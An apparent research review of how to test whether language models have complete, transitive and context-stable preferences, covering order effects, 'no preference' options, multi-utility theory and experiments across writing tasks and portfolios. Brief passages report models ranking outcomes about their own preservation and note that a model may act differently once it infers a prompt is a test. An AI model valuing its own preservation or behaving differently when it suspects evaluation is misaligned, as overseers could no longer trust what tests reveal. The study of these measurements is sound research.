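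An agent can have complete preferences without being decisive. If it is indifferent between all outcomes, its preferences are complete, but it has no confidence in any choice. An agent with incomplete preferences could still be decisive if it settled every unranked pair by picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. Its answers would be fully confident and would not change with the order of presentation. Decisiveness is useful for predicting what a model will answer, but it changes with temperature and with the number of close pairs in the list.

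Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from order effects. Sometimes a model picks the same letter after the two options are swapped, which means it chooses a different option each time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret these flips as expressing indifference. Tak and colleagues count them as violations of completeness. They also count replies such as "incomparable" as violations, even though their prompt allows only "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

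Mazeika and colleagues support their reading with two results. They get a better fit by averaging over both orders, which counts a flip as a 50–50 answer. And when GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, it always took the car at 1,000 dollars, answered "A" in both orders at 3,000 dollars, and always took the money at 10,000 dollars.

Buchanan and Foster provide some independent support. They offered models two identical portfolios, where indifference is the only sensible attitude. Nine of the 12 models put more than 95 per cent of the probability on one of the two labels on average, so models do tend to settle on one letter even when the options are the same.

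None of this shows that a model that settles on a letter is indifferent. A gap in its preferences would also produce answers that a 50–50 split describes well. An agent with a gap between the car and 3,000 dollars could still prefer 10,000 dollars to the car and the car to 1,000 dollars, so sums closer to 3,000 dollars are more informative. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and 3,000 dollars, it should already prefer 3,100 dollars to the car.

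A strong preference for one letter can also hide such a shift. Suppose the kayak's score exceeds the horse's by d, and the first position adds 5 to an option's score. With d = 2, the model would pick the kayak 88 per cent of the time if position had no effect. Instead, it picks the kayak 99.9 per cent of the time when it comes first and 5 per cent when it comes second. The average rises only from 50 to 52 per cent as d goes from 0 to 2, which looks like a gap. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives ((d + 5) + (d − 5))/2 = d, which removes the bias and reveals the shift. This requires the token scores, because a few sampled letters are too few to distinguish 99.9 per cent from 100.

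### When models may decline to choose

Another approach is to give the model a "No preference" option. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this with one of the best-known findings from forced choices, that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They used the same 11 countries as Mazeika and colleagues and had GPT-4o compare every pair in both directions, three times each, at temperature 1.0. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o's ratings ranked the countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score of 0.50.

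Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format of the question. The experiment shows that a forced scale can produce a ranking that the model does not report when it can answer neutrally. The neutral answers are harder to interpret, because they could reflect indifference, a gap in the model's preferences, or a trained reluctance to rank lives by nationality.

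Testing unequal numbers of lives would help distinguish the possible meanings of "No preference". An agent that values all lives equally should prefer saving 11 people in one country to saving 10 in another. If GPT-4o still answered "No preference", it would not be valuing the lives equally. If it also answered "No preference" to 11 lives against 10 in the same country, it would probably be refusing to compare lives at all.

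For the same reason, the neutral answers can explain only part of the original finding. An indifferent model forced to choose might use nationality as a tie-breaker, but a tie-breaker matters only when the options are otherwise equal. It could not explain why a model would give up ten lives in one country for one life in another, which is the kind of trade Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's forced choices.

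Models also have to recognise when a comparison has no answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that they often do not. Their prompts gave someone's ranking of single items and asked, among other things, which of two bundles that person prefers. If the ranking is a, b, c, d from best to worst, the bundle of a and c is better than b and d, because a ranks above b and c ranks above d. But the ranking doesn't determine whether a and d are better than b and c, because a is the best item and d is the worst.

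GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B all ranked almost every such undetermined pair. They compared the best item in each bundle and broke ties with the next-best items. They did this even when one bundle contained a single item and the other contained 20, and few of their answers included a note that this rule was an assumption. The results barely changed when answers with such a note were counted as correct.

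Another task listed some pairwise preferences in the prompt and asked whether they implied a preference between two further items. Claude and Gemini often gave a preference when none was implied, for example by counting how many items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake and labelled items incomparable when a chain of preferences connected them. Adding a multiple-choice option for "not enough information" made Gemini better at detecting cases where no preference was implied, but Claude then also chose it in cases where one was.

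These experiments test reasoning about someone else's preferences. The person in the prompt may well have a complete ranking of bundles that the prompt does not reveal, so the correct reply reflects missing information rather than a gap in that person's preferences, and we can't infer a model's own preferences directly from its mistakes. The experiments are still relevant to how we could measure those preferences. If Hosseini and colleagues found models both overusing and underusing this kind of reply where the right answer was known, we can't assume that "I cannot compare these" is accurate where the right answer is unknown.

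### One-way utility and sets of utilities

If a model's preferences do have gaps, no utility function in the usual sense represents them. Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), proposed a function that works in one direction only:

- if x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y);
- if x ~ y, then u(x) = u(y).

We can't infer a preference for x over y from u(x) > u(y), since the inequality may also hold when the two are unranked. For a finite list with some unranked pairs, we can still get a one-way utility by counting, for each option, how many options it is at least as good as. This works if the relation is transitive and every option is at least as good as itself. With the kayak, the horse and the kayak plus 100 dollars, the counts are 1, 1 and 2. They correctly put the kayak with the money above the plain kayak, but they also put it above the horse, even though those two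 are unranked.

Anyone who maximises a one-way utility will never pick an option worse than another available one, so the function can still guide choices. But it gives every option a number, so it doesn't show which pairs the preferences leave unranked. Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, discusses the same loss of information in another field, where researchers use a single number, Shannon entropy, in place of an incomplete ordering that ranks probability distributions by uncertainty.

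A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some options unranked. In a multi-utility representation, x ≿ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. Two options are unranked when one function gives x the higher value and another gives y the higher value. For the job seeker who can't rank two jobs when one has the higher salary and the other has more leave, two functions are enough, one equal to the salary and the other to the days of leave.

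Every transitive relation in which each option is at least as good as itself has such a representation. For each option z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ≿ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every z, then u_y(x) ≥ u_y(y) = 1, so x ≿ y. Adding up all these functions gives the count from before, which ranks every pair of options, including pairs that ≿ leaves unranked.

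The functions u_z jump between 0 and 1, so Debreu's question about continuity comes up again. In 2011, Özgür Evren and Efe Ok studied when preferences can be represented by a set of functions that are all continuous. For lotteries, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that preferences satisfying independence and a suitable form of continuity can be represented by a set of utility functions. One lottery is then at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

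A model may be unable to rank two options because its utility functions disagree or because it is unsure of the probabilities. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in tastes, where there is one probability distribution and several utility functions, from indecisiveness in beliefs, where there is one utility function and several distributions. A model that cannot rank a kayak against a horse would be indecisive in tastes. If it can rank prizes but cannot choose between winning a kayak if it rains in Lima tomorrow and winning one if it rains in Oslo, the cause is more likely its beliefs. An experiment on completeness should therefore begin with guaranteed outcomes.

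An agent with several utility functions could make a forced choice by drawing one of them at random and following it. Suppose it has two equally likely functions, one ranking the horse first and the other ranking it last, and both rank the kayak with 100 dollars above the kayak alone. It then picks the kayak over the horse half the time, and adding 100 dollars to the kayak doesn't change that. A mixture of complete rankings would produce exactly the same choices. The small-improvement test therefore cannot distinguish a model with one incomplete ranking from a model that uses a different complete ranking each time it reasons. It can rule out a single complete ranking behind all the answers.

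### How choices can reveal indecision

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that choice data can sometimes distinguish indifference from indecisiveness, although economists had long assumed that preferences inferred from choices must be complete. As Ok and Tserenjigmid describe the criterion, an agent is indifferent between x and y only if every option strictly better than one is strictly better than the other, and every option strictly worse than one is strictly worse than the other. If a third option, such as A+ in the small-improvement test, is strictly better than x but not strictly better than y, the agent is indecisive between x and y.

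Indifference and incomparability also lead to different choices from menus of three. An agent with a gap in its preferences might pick either option from A and B alone. From A, A+ and B, it might pick A+ or B, but never A, because A+ is better. An indifferent agent would pick only A+ from the larger menu. The textbook consistency condition rules out the choices of the agent with a gap. It says that if B is acceptable in the larger menu, and A is as acceptable as B in the smaller one, then A should be acceptable in the larger menu too. Eliaz and Ok use a weaker condition, which requires an option to be acceptable only if the agent's choices reveal it to be no worse than each of the acceptable options. A fails this test against A+, so the agent may reject it.

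*Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) adds that the criterion for indifference places no further restriction on the choices, so it affects only how we describe them. If none of the options we test separates x from y, we call the agent indifferent. An option we didn't test might still have revealed a gap, so the method can find gaps but can't show that there are none.

Ok and Tserenjigmid extend the criterion to choice probabilities, where x ≻ y means that the agent always picks x over y. They warn that a chooser who gives every option some probability passes the test for indifference trivially. A language model at any positive temperature does give every option some probability, so the test is useless for it if the definition is taken literally. A researcher needs a cutoff, such as treating a probability of at least 0.95 as a strict preference, and should check whether the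 conclusion holds under a different cutoff.

Experiments with people suggest that incomplete preferences are common enough to look for. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), subjects could select several options from each menu, and some did not have to choose at all. Models with stable preferences explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of subjects well, and a model with incomplete preferences was the best explanation for 22 per cent of all subjects. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), where some subjects could defer, a similar account explained most subjects in one group whose behaviour did not fit standard rational choice. These subjects seem to choose when one option is best and defer when none is. If they had been forced to choose, the answers they gave instead of deferring would have looked like ordinary choices.

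### A design for testing completeness

An experiment on a language model could combine these methods. The researcher starts with pairs of unlike outcomes, such as the kayak and the horse, and finds the sum of money that brings each pair close to a tie. The main test should then use different wordings from this search, to reveal pairs that looked tied only because of chance or a quirk of one wording.

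For each pair, the researcher then adds money in steps, first to one side and then to the other, and presents every step in both orders. If the model answers with a single token, the token scores give the log-odds directly. If it reasons first, each step near the middle needs several hundred runs. The experiment should also include identical options, which reveal any preference for a letter, and pairs that differ only in the amount of money, which show whether the model compares such options at all.

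Suppose the model picks A over B half the time, and that A+ and A++ are one and two steps better than A. The possible causes then lead to different choice probabilities:

| Cause of the tie between A and B | A+ over A | A+ over B | A++ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference with logit noise, each step worth 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Differences below a fixed threshold go unnoticed | 1 | 0.5 or 1 | 1 |
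| Preferential gap wider than two steps | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal to compare such options | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a separate set of runs, the model can reply "A", "B", "equally good" or "cannot compare". Since models misuse such replies, the researcher should compare them with the forced choices. If "cannot compare" is accurate, it should appear mainly where the choice probability stays level as the sum rises, and disappear once the sum is large enough to settle the choice. "Equally good" should appear only in a narrow range around the tie. The menu of A, A+ and B gives another check that does not depend on these words, because a model with a gap should keep picking B, while an indifferent model should mostly stop picking it.

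If the plateau were wide and persisted across wordings, and the model clearly preferred each step to the one before, that would be good evidence that no single ranking covers the pair. If there were no plateau, that would show only that any gap is narrower than the smallest step whose effect the experiment could detect. For example, steps of 100 dollars could miss a gap between the kayak and the horse that 50 dollars would close.

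## What counts as the same option in two contexts

Debreu's theorem starts from a set of options and a preference relation on that set. It does not include contexts, so before applying it, a researcher has to decide when two prompts offer the same options. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee in one prompt and coffee over tea in another. If the only options are tea and coffee, the two choices conflict. But if the first prompt asks about a drink at midnight and the second about a drink at breakfast, there may be four options: tea at midnight, coffee at midnight, tea at breakfast and coffee at breakfast. A utility function can then rank tea above coffee at midnight and coffee above tea at breakfast.

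A model's choices can depend on context in three ways:

1. One utility function u fits the choices in every context.
2. Each context c has its own utility function u_c, but no single function fits them all.
3. In at least one context, no utility function fits the choices.

A single utility function may not fit every context, even if no context contains a cycle. Suppose a model prefers A to B in the first context, B to C in the second, and C to A in the third. Each context has a utility function, since two numbers are enough to represent one choice. Any two of the contexts also share a function. The choices form a cycle only when we combine all three.

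Separate utility functions for each context amount to one function on a longer list of options. For example, if coffee at breakfast and coffee at midnight are different options, one function can give them different numbers. Whether a model has one utility function or several therefore depends partly on which differences we treat as making a new option.

### The pooled test

Once we have fixed the list of options, we can test for a single function by pooling the comparisons from every context. Each comparison is either a strict preference or a tie, and a tie counts in both directions. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, proves that a finite list of such comparisons fits a utility function exactly when it contains no cycle with a strict step. Such a cycle is a chain

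x₁ ≿ x₂ ≿ … ≿ xₙ ≿ x₁

in which at least one comparison is strict. The utility function here need only be one-way, in Aumann's sense: it must respect every strict preference and every tie on the list.

Such a cycle rules out a utility function for the same reason as the cycle of the kayak, the horse and the storage. Without such a cycle, we can construct the function. We first group options that chains of comparisons connect in both directions. All the comparisons within a group are then ties, so its members can share a number. We find a group that beats no other group and give it the number 1. We remove it, find a group that beats none of those left, give it the number 2, and continue until every group has a number.

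Ties matter in this test, as they did with the cups of coffee. If a model picks A and B equally often in the first context, picks B over C in the second, and picks C over A in the third, no utility function fits its choices, even though they contain no cycle of strict preferences.

The test also needs some strict preferences. Dean points out that if each choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the other, any data fit a utility function, because we can give every option the same number. Someone who sometimes buys a screwdriver with a red handle and sometimes one with a blue handle may not care about the colour. With a language model, a researcher can use repeated answers to count a preference as strict when the probability of choosing one option is clearly above one half, and leave out pairs for which the evidence is unclear.

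A model's preferences can be complete even if a researcher hasn't asked about every pair of options. Suppose a researcher asks about A and B in one context and about C and D in another, and the model picks A and C. The data don't show whether the model has a preferential gap between A and C, because nobody asked it to compare them. Six strict rankings of the four options fit its answers. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, cite Suzumura's 1976 proof that a relation can be extended to a complete and transitive one exactly when it has no cycle containing a strict preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a rational agent could complete its preferences without breaking the other rules of rationality, especially transitivity.

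The missing answers limit what we can conclude from a pass. The fitted function may have u(A) > u(C) only because we had to put the two options in some order. If 499 comparisons link 500 outcomes without forming a loop, the model passes the test whatever it answers. An experiment on contexts should therefore use the same options in several contexts, so that comparisons from different contexts form loops.

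### How finer descriptions make the test trivial

The test assumes that A in one context is the same option as A in another. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses dropping that assumption, using an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, but his reasons make sense. The cycle disappears if we split "staying at home" into two options. He then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home as a coward last.

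The same method works for preferences that make much less sense. In Filipović's second example, Herb wants only the highest return on his shares, but he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of investing in Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. We can split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". Ranking the first at the top and the second at the bottom removes the cycle. Broome concluded that transitivity rules out nothing if we may split options however we like.

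If we labeled every option in the pooled test with its question, no option would appear in two questions, so the comparisons could never form a cycle. We could then fit any answers by giving each chosen option the number 1 and each rejected option the number 0. Schwarz describes the same difficulty for economists in *Objects of revealed preference*. To avoid prejudging what someone cares about, we might describe an apple as one taken on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative was a banana. But that option never comes up again, so we can't use the choice to predict another one.

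Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, applied this point to AI agents. An agent's history is everything it has observed and done. A utility function can assign 1 to a history if every action in it is one that the agent would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent then always gets the highest possible utility, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function, and so does a language model that picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the storage and the storage over the kayak. Shah concluded that coherence arguments cannot by themselves show that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

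*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepts that any behaviour is optimal if we can freely assign rewards to the steps along the way. But its theorem assigns value only to the final state, and coherence then does restrict what an agent can do. In a pairwise experiment, the outcomes described in the options play the role of the final state, and no utility function over the kayak, the horse and the storage fits the cyclic answers. Shah's argument therefore refutes the claim that a model is special because its choices maximise some utility function over something, but not the claim that its choices fit a utility function over a list of options that the researcher fixed before seeing the answers.

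### Which differences may count

The list has to come from somewhere other than the choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Philosophers disagree about what that something should be.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can list them separately but require the agent to be indifferent between them unless there is such a difference. If staying at home would be cowardly, Maurice has a good reason to distinguish the two ways of staying at home. Herb has no such reason to distinguish between Fiat shares offered alongside different alternatives, because he cares only about returns and a Fiat share pays the same whatever else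 was on offer.

This answer conflicts with the idea, often traced to David Hume, that rationality restricts only combinations of preferences, not individual ones. It also leaves hard cases. In Filipović's example, Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a mountain trip. It is unclear whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to count staying home after turning down the trip as a separate option, and if it is, why Herb's hatred is not.

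James Dreier's answer relies on the agent's own preferences. Maurice can imagine staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative is no longer Rome. But his finer preferences are transitive if and only if he would prefer to stay at home. Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too, by reporting that he likes Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault better than Volkswagen. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, adds that someone with good reasons can fail the test. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but hers arises because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She has no reason to prefer staying at home to mountaineering under any description,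 so she fails Dreier's test.

Mamou's own view is that decision theory presupposes that options are described with everything that matters to the agent, and that a separate theory should cover when a description is adequate. Filipović replies that which alternative is on offer does matter to Herb, so this standard would excuse him too. Filipović suggests leaving the options coarsely described and accepting that transitivity is required only in some domains.

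For experiments on language models, Broome's approach has a practical advantage over the other two because a researcher can apply it before collecting any data and without asking the model what it cares about. A model's answer to Dreier's question would be one more stated preference, possibly made up to fit its earlier choices.

### Choices from larger menus

The other options on offer can also affect a choice, and pairwise questions reveal only part of this effect. Sen's conditions α and β cover menus of any size. C(S) denotes the set of options an agent is willing to choose from a menu S.

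- α: if x is in C(T), and the smaller menu S is part of T and contains x, then x is in C(S).
- β: if x and y are both in C(S), S is part of T, and y is in C(T), then x is in C(T).

According to α, the best option in a large menu is still the best after we remove some of the others. According to β, if two options tie for best in a small menu, either both or neither are among the best in a larger one. β is the textbook condition that an agent with a preferential gap can break. Dean shows that when the data cover every menu, a utility function fits the choices if and only if α and β both hold.

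Pairwise answers alone can never violate either condition, so they don't show how a model chooses from larger menus. Suppose a model's pairwise choices rank the kayak first, the horse second and the storage third. When offered all three, it may pick the horse. This violates α, because the model picks the horse from the large menu but not from the pair of kayak and horse. Utilities fitted to the pairs would have predicted the kayak. Ten options form 1,023 menus, of which 45 are pairs, but Dean notes that the theorem only needs the data to include all menus of two and three options, which makes 165 questions.

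Sen's examples show that such a choice can be reasonable. A polite guest takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one last apple, but takes an apple when there are two. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine. In the second example, the menu gives information about the acquaintance, which Sen calls the menu's epistemic value. Similarly, if a prompt lets a language model summarise a file, archive it or secretly send it to a competitor, the model may infer from the third option that the prompt is a test, and this could change how it chooses between the first two.

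Politeness can also produce a cycle in pairwise choices. In a version Mamou describes, a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one.

Bossert and Suzumura count the last apple as the same option in every menu, but record that good manners forbid taking it from that one. They require the chosen option to be at least as good as the permitted options only. When one option in a pair is forbidden, choosing the other therefore reveals no preference. If a model's instructions forbid an option in one context, a researcher can drop that comparison from the pooled test. But Bossert and Suzumura allow any set of prohibitions, so a researcher who added them after seeing the answers could declare the rejected option in every pair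 forbidden and leave no comparisons to test.

A violation of α shows that no utility function over the listed options fits the choices, but it does not prove that the agent is irrational. *Rational choice* defines an agent as rational if no sequence of its decisions can lead to an outcome that it would not have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. This definition restricts choices, but it implies neither α nor β.

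### A working rule for prompts

Before an experiment, a researcher can adopt the rule that changing the order of the options, their labels or the layout of the prompt never makes a new option. Under this rule, changing the role or the stakes may make one, but only if it affects the consequences of the choice or the chooser's duties. The researcher should write that difference into the option's description before collecting answers.

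Under Broome's principle, order and labels don't make an option different, because a kayak is no better for coming first or being called "Option A". Schwarz's discussion suggests the objection that an agent could simply prefer whatever is on the left. A model that always answers "A" does maximise a utility function, with 1 for the first position and 0 for the second. But that function ranks positions, while the researcher wanted to know how the model ranks kayaks and horses.

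Deciding whether a role changes the options takes more judgement. Suppose a model has to spend a budget on either vaccinations or a bridge. If one prompt makes it a health minister and another a transport minister, its duties differ, so choosing the bridge may be a different option in each. If a prompt only tells the model to talk like a pirate, the options stay the same. Earlier conversation can also change the options. A user's remark that they cannot swim changes what a kayak would do for them, whereas a chat about recipes does not.

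Writing the difference into the option also makes the new description testable. A researcher can offer "coffee at midnight" against "tea at midnight", "tea at breakfast" and "coffee at breakfast", so each option can appear in several questions and the model's choices can form cycles. "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" can appear in only one real choice, so it can never fail a test. If the model ranks the two midnight drinks differently in the midnight prompt and in a neutral prompt that states the time, the description omits whatever changed the choice.

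Under this rule, position bias alone can make a model fail. If a model picks whichever of the kayak and the horse comes first, the pooled data contain both kayak ≻ horse and horse ≻ kayak, which is a cycle. Order effects are common, so few models are likely to pass this version of the test. A researcher can average the log-odds over both orders before pooling, but a pass then shows only that one ranking fits the choices after correcting for position.

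## Experiments on choices across contexts

Researchers who study context tend to average over both orders of the options and then vary a larger part of the context, such as the surrounding task, the role assigned to the model, the number of options or the answer format. The main experiments compare fitted utilities or choice probabilities across contexts, but do not look for cycles in the choices pooled across contexts. They therefore give only indirect evidence about whether one utility function fits every context, each context has its own, or some contexts have none.

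### Fifty outcomes in five writing tasks

In the most direct test, Trhlik and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues had used. In four of the five contexts, a line at the top of the prompt set a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. A line after the options told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The fifth context, "neutral", contained only the question.

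The researchers asked each language model about all 1,225 pairs of the fifty outcomes, so they did not have to infer any choices from a fitted model. They asked about each pair ten times in each order in each of five contexts, which gave 122,500 answers per language model. They then fitted a separate Thurstone model to the answers from each context and compared the resulting rankings.

The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The broad order stayed the same, with saved lives above money and money above debt. But over such a varied list, the correlation can be high even when many outcomes change rank slightly. An outcome moved by about 2.5 places on average between two contexts, which means that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of pairs swapped order. Sampling noise accounts for some of these swaps. After correcting for the number of tests, the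 researchers still found a significant change of rank in 21.9 per cent of cases, where a case is one outcome, one model and two contexts. The share ranged from 12 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Domain | Average move (places out of 50) | Significant changes | Rank correlation within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 | 34% | 0.92 |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% | 0.88 |
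| The model's own preservation | 2.7 | 22% | 0.94 |
| Resources and access for AI | 2.7 | 19% | 0.96 |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% | 0.94 |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% | 0.96 |

Trhlik and colleagues attribute the differences between domains to objective grounding, which they think is weakest for animals, human life and self-preservation. But the differences may depend as much on how far apart the outcomes in each domain are in value. The outcomes about human life are a death averted or a year of life added in one of seven regions, so many of them are probably close in value, while world events range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

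Close spacing can't explain all the differences between contexts. Sums of money have an obvious order, yet the correlation within Claude's money domain fell to 0.60 for the least correlated pair of contexts, because Claude ranked debts higher when writing for Reddit. In the school essays, for six of the seven regions, Claude also ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting one death there. It did so for two regions in the video scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

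These reversals are evidence against a single utility function for all contexts. But fitting a Thurstone model doesn't show that each context has its own utility function.

A companion experiment compared the effect of changing the writing task with the effects of rewording the prompt and changing the temperature. The same models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as vibes and life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37 per cent). Rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. A significant result means that the model's choice probabilities changed, which can happen without any majority choice changing. Across all five models, the writing task also made a difference in 31 per cent of tests on democracy and life expectancy,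 for which there is factual evidence.

Results in the neutral context differed from the average across contexts. In the utility experiment, its rankings were further from the rest than those from any other context except the Reddit task. In the country experiment, all five models favoured richer countries (the "Global North") more in the neutral context than on average. Mazeika and colleagues used a similarly bare question, so they measured utilities in only one of many possible contexts.

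### Exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether the ratio between two utilities stays the same across contexts. An ordinal utility function has no meaningful ratios, so they relied on the Thurstone model's assumptions about noise and set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median result ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude, with an average of 2.47 over the models.

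Part of this variation is noise, since the largest of five estimates would exceed the smallest even if nothing had changed. Ratios also become erratic when one outcome is close to zero, which may be why a tenth of the pairs varied by a factor of about 22 or more. The median pair changed by an average factor of 1.55 between two contexts.

The ratio between the utility of a life and that of a large sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89 across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double, but that follows only if utility is proportional to money. Suppose instead that multiplying a sum by ten adds one unit of utility, so that $1 has a utility of 0 and $1 million has a utility of 6. A life with a utility of 6 in one context is worth $1 million there. In a context where its utility is 1.89 times as high, it is worth about $220 billion.

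### When the context changes the option

A defender of a single utility function could reply that the writing task changes the options. A model asked to choose within a Reddit post may be choosing what to write, and a debt may make a better story. If the model is instead choosing between the events themselves, the options stay the same under Broome's principle, because averting a death is the same event whether or not anyone writes about it. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences shift or only their guesses about what the user expects. A researcher could test this by asking the model, in a neutral prompt, which of two outcomes would be favoured in a Reddit post. If the answers matched the ranking from the Reddit context, the choices in that context would reflect what suits the format.

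Experiments on roles also change the options along with the context. In *Alignment Revisited*, GPT-4.1 had to explain why someone who contributes 5 per cent less than others wants equal bonuses. When the person was a colleague, it answered that he wanted more money. When the prompt put the model in that position, it answered that performance is hard to measure. Across 23 principles, the share of answers that followed a principle differed between general questions and concrete scenarios by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These results show that roles and details affect the answers, but "he wants more money" and "you want more money" are different options, so one utility function could fit both answers.

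Irrelevant context can also change what a model chooses. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models select pronouns and added text that, in theory, had no bearing on the answer. The models' choices shifted, and features such as the gender of a pronoun for an unrelated person became the best predictors of those choices. The task isn't about preferences, but the result makes it less likely that context effects always reflect a sensible redescription of the options.

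### Portfolios and token scores

Financial portfolios avoid much of this ambiguity because two numbers describe each option completely. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of each portfolio and had them choose by answering with one letter and no reasoning.

They read the token scores of the letters as utilities. Suppose each letter has a fixed utility equal to its score, and the model adds a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the letter with the highest total. The resulting probabilities are exactly those that the software computes from the scores. Within a single prompt, the scores therefore form a utility function automatically. To compare prompts, Buchanan and Foster assume that

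score = κV + ζ,

where V is the utility of the portfolio, κ is the same in every prompt, and ζ is a shift that affects all the letters in one prompt equally. The shift cancels when we subtract one score from another. Whether V really stays the same from prompt to prompt is then something to test, and they defined six indices for this purpose.

| Index | What it measures | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
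| Completeness | Probability that the answer is one of the labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | How evenly the model splits between two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | How often it favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | How often it favours a over c after favouring a over b and b over c | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | How often its choice switches along a path of intermediate portfolios | 1.000 |
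| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How little the odds between two portfolios change when a worse third is added | 0.122–0.920 |

The high scores for transitivity are partly due to averaging the log-odds over both orders, which corrects for position. The task also helps, since a model that applies any one formula to return and risk cannot choose in a cycle. For the seven models with public weights, the formula

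V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

with expected return μ, standard deviation σ and risk aversion β, explains 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the corrected log-odds. Coin flips would score 0.5 on the transitivity index, so the results are good evidence of a ranking. The continuity score says less, because a model can fail only if its choice switches outside the tested grid.

A model can pass these tests and still rank the same portfolios differently when the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the seven open models with two other wordings. Gemma 4's risk aversion stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 with the standard wording to 0.00015 when the prompt presented the numbers in a compact format.

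With the standard wording, the fitted formulas imply that Llama prefers a portfolio with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 per cent to a riskier one with 12 and 40 per cent. With the compact wording, they imply the opposite preference. Yet Llama's transitivity score was at least 0.979 with every wording. This pattern fits the hypothesis of a separate utility function for each context, but both preferences are weak. The formulas predict that Llama would pick the safer portfolio 57 per cent of the time with the standard wording and the riskier one 53 per cent of the time with the compact wording.

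### How much the order of the options matters

The reflexivity index does not correct for position, and most models score low on it because they keep choosing the same letter. This is harmless by itself, since the two portfolios are identical. It is more useful to measure how often position decides between portfolios that differ. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the open models picked the same position after the options were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 per cent of those between portfolios of nearly equal utility.

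The estimated effect of position grew with written reasoning in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, and in one of them it also changed direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds, which would raise the chance of picking the first of two equal portfolios from 54 to 93 per cent.

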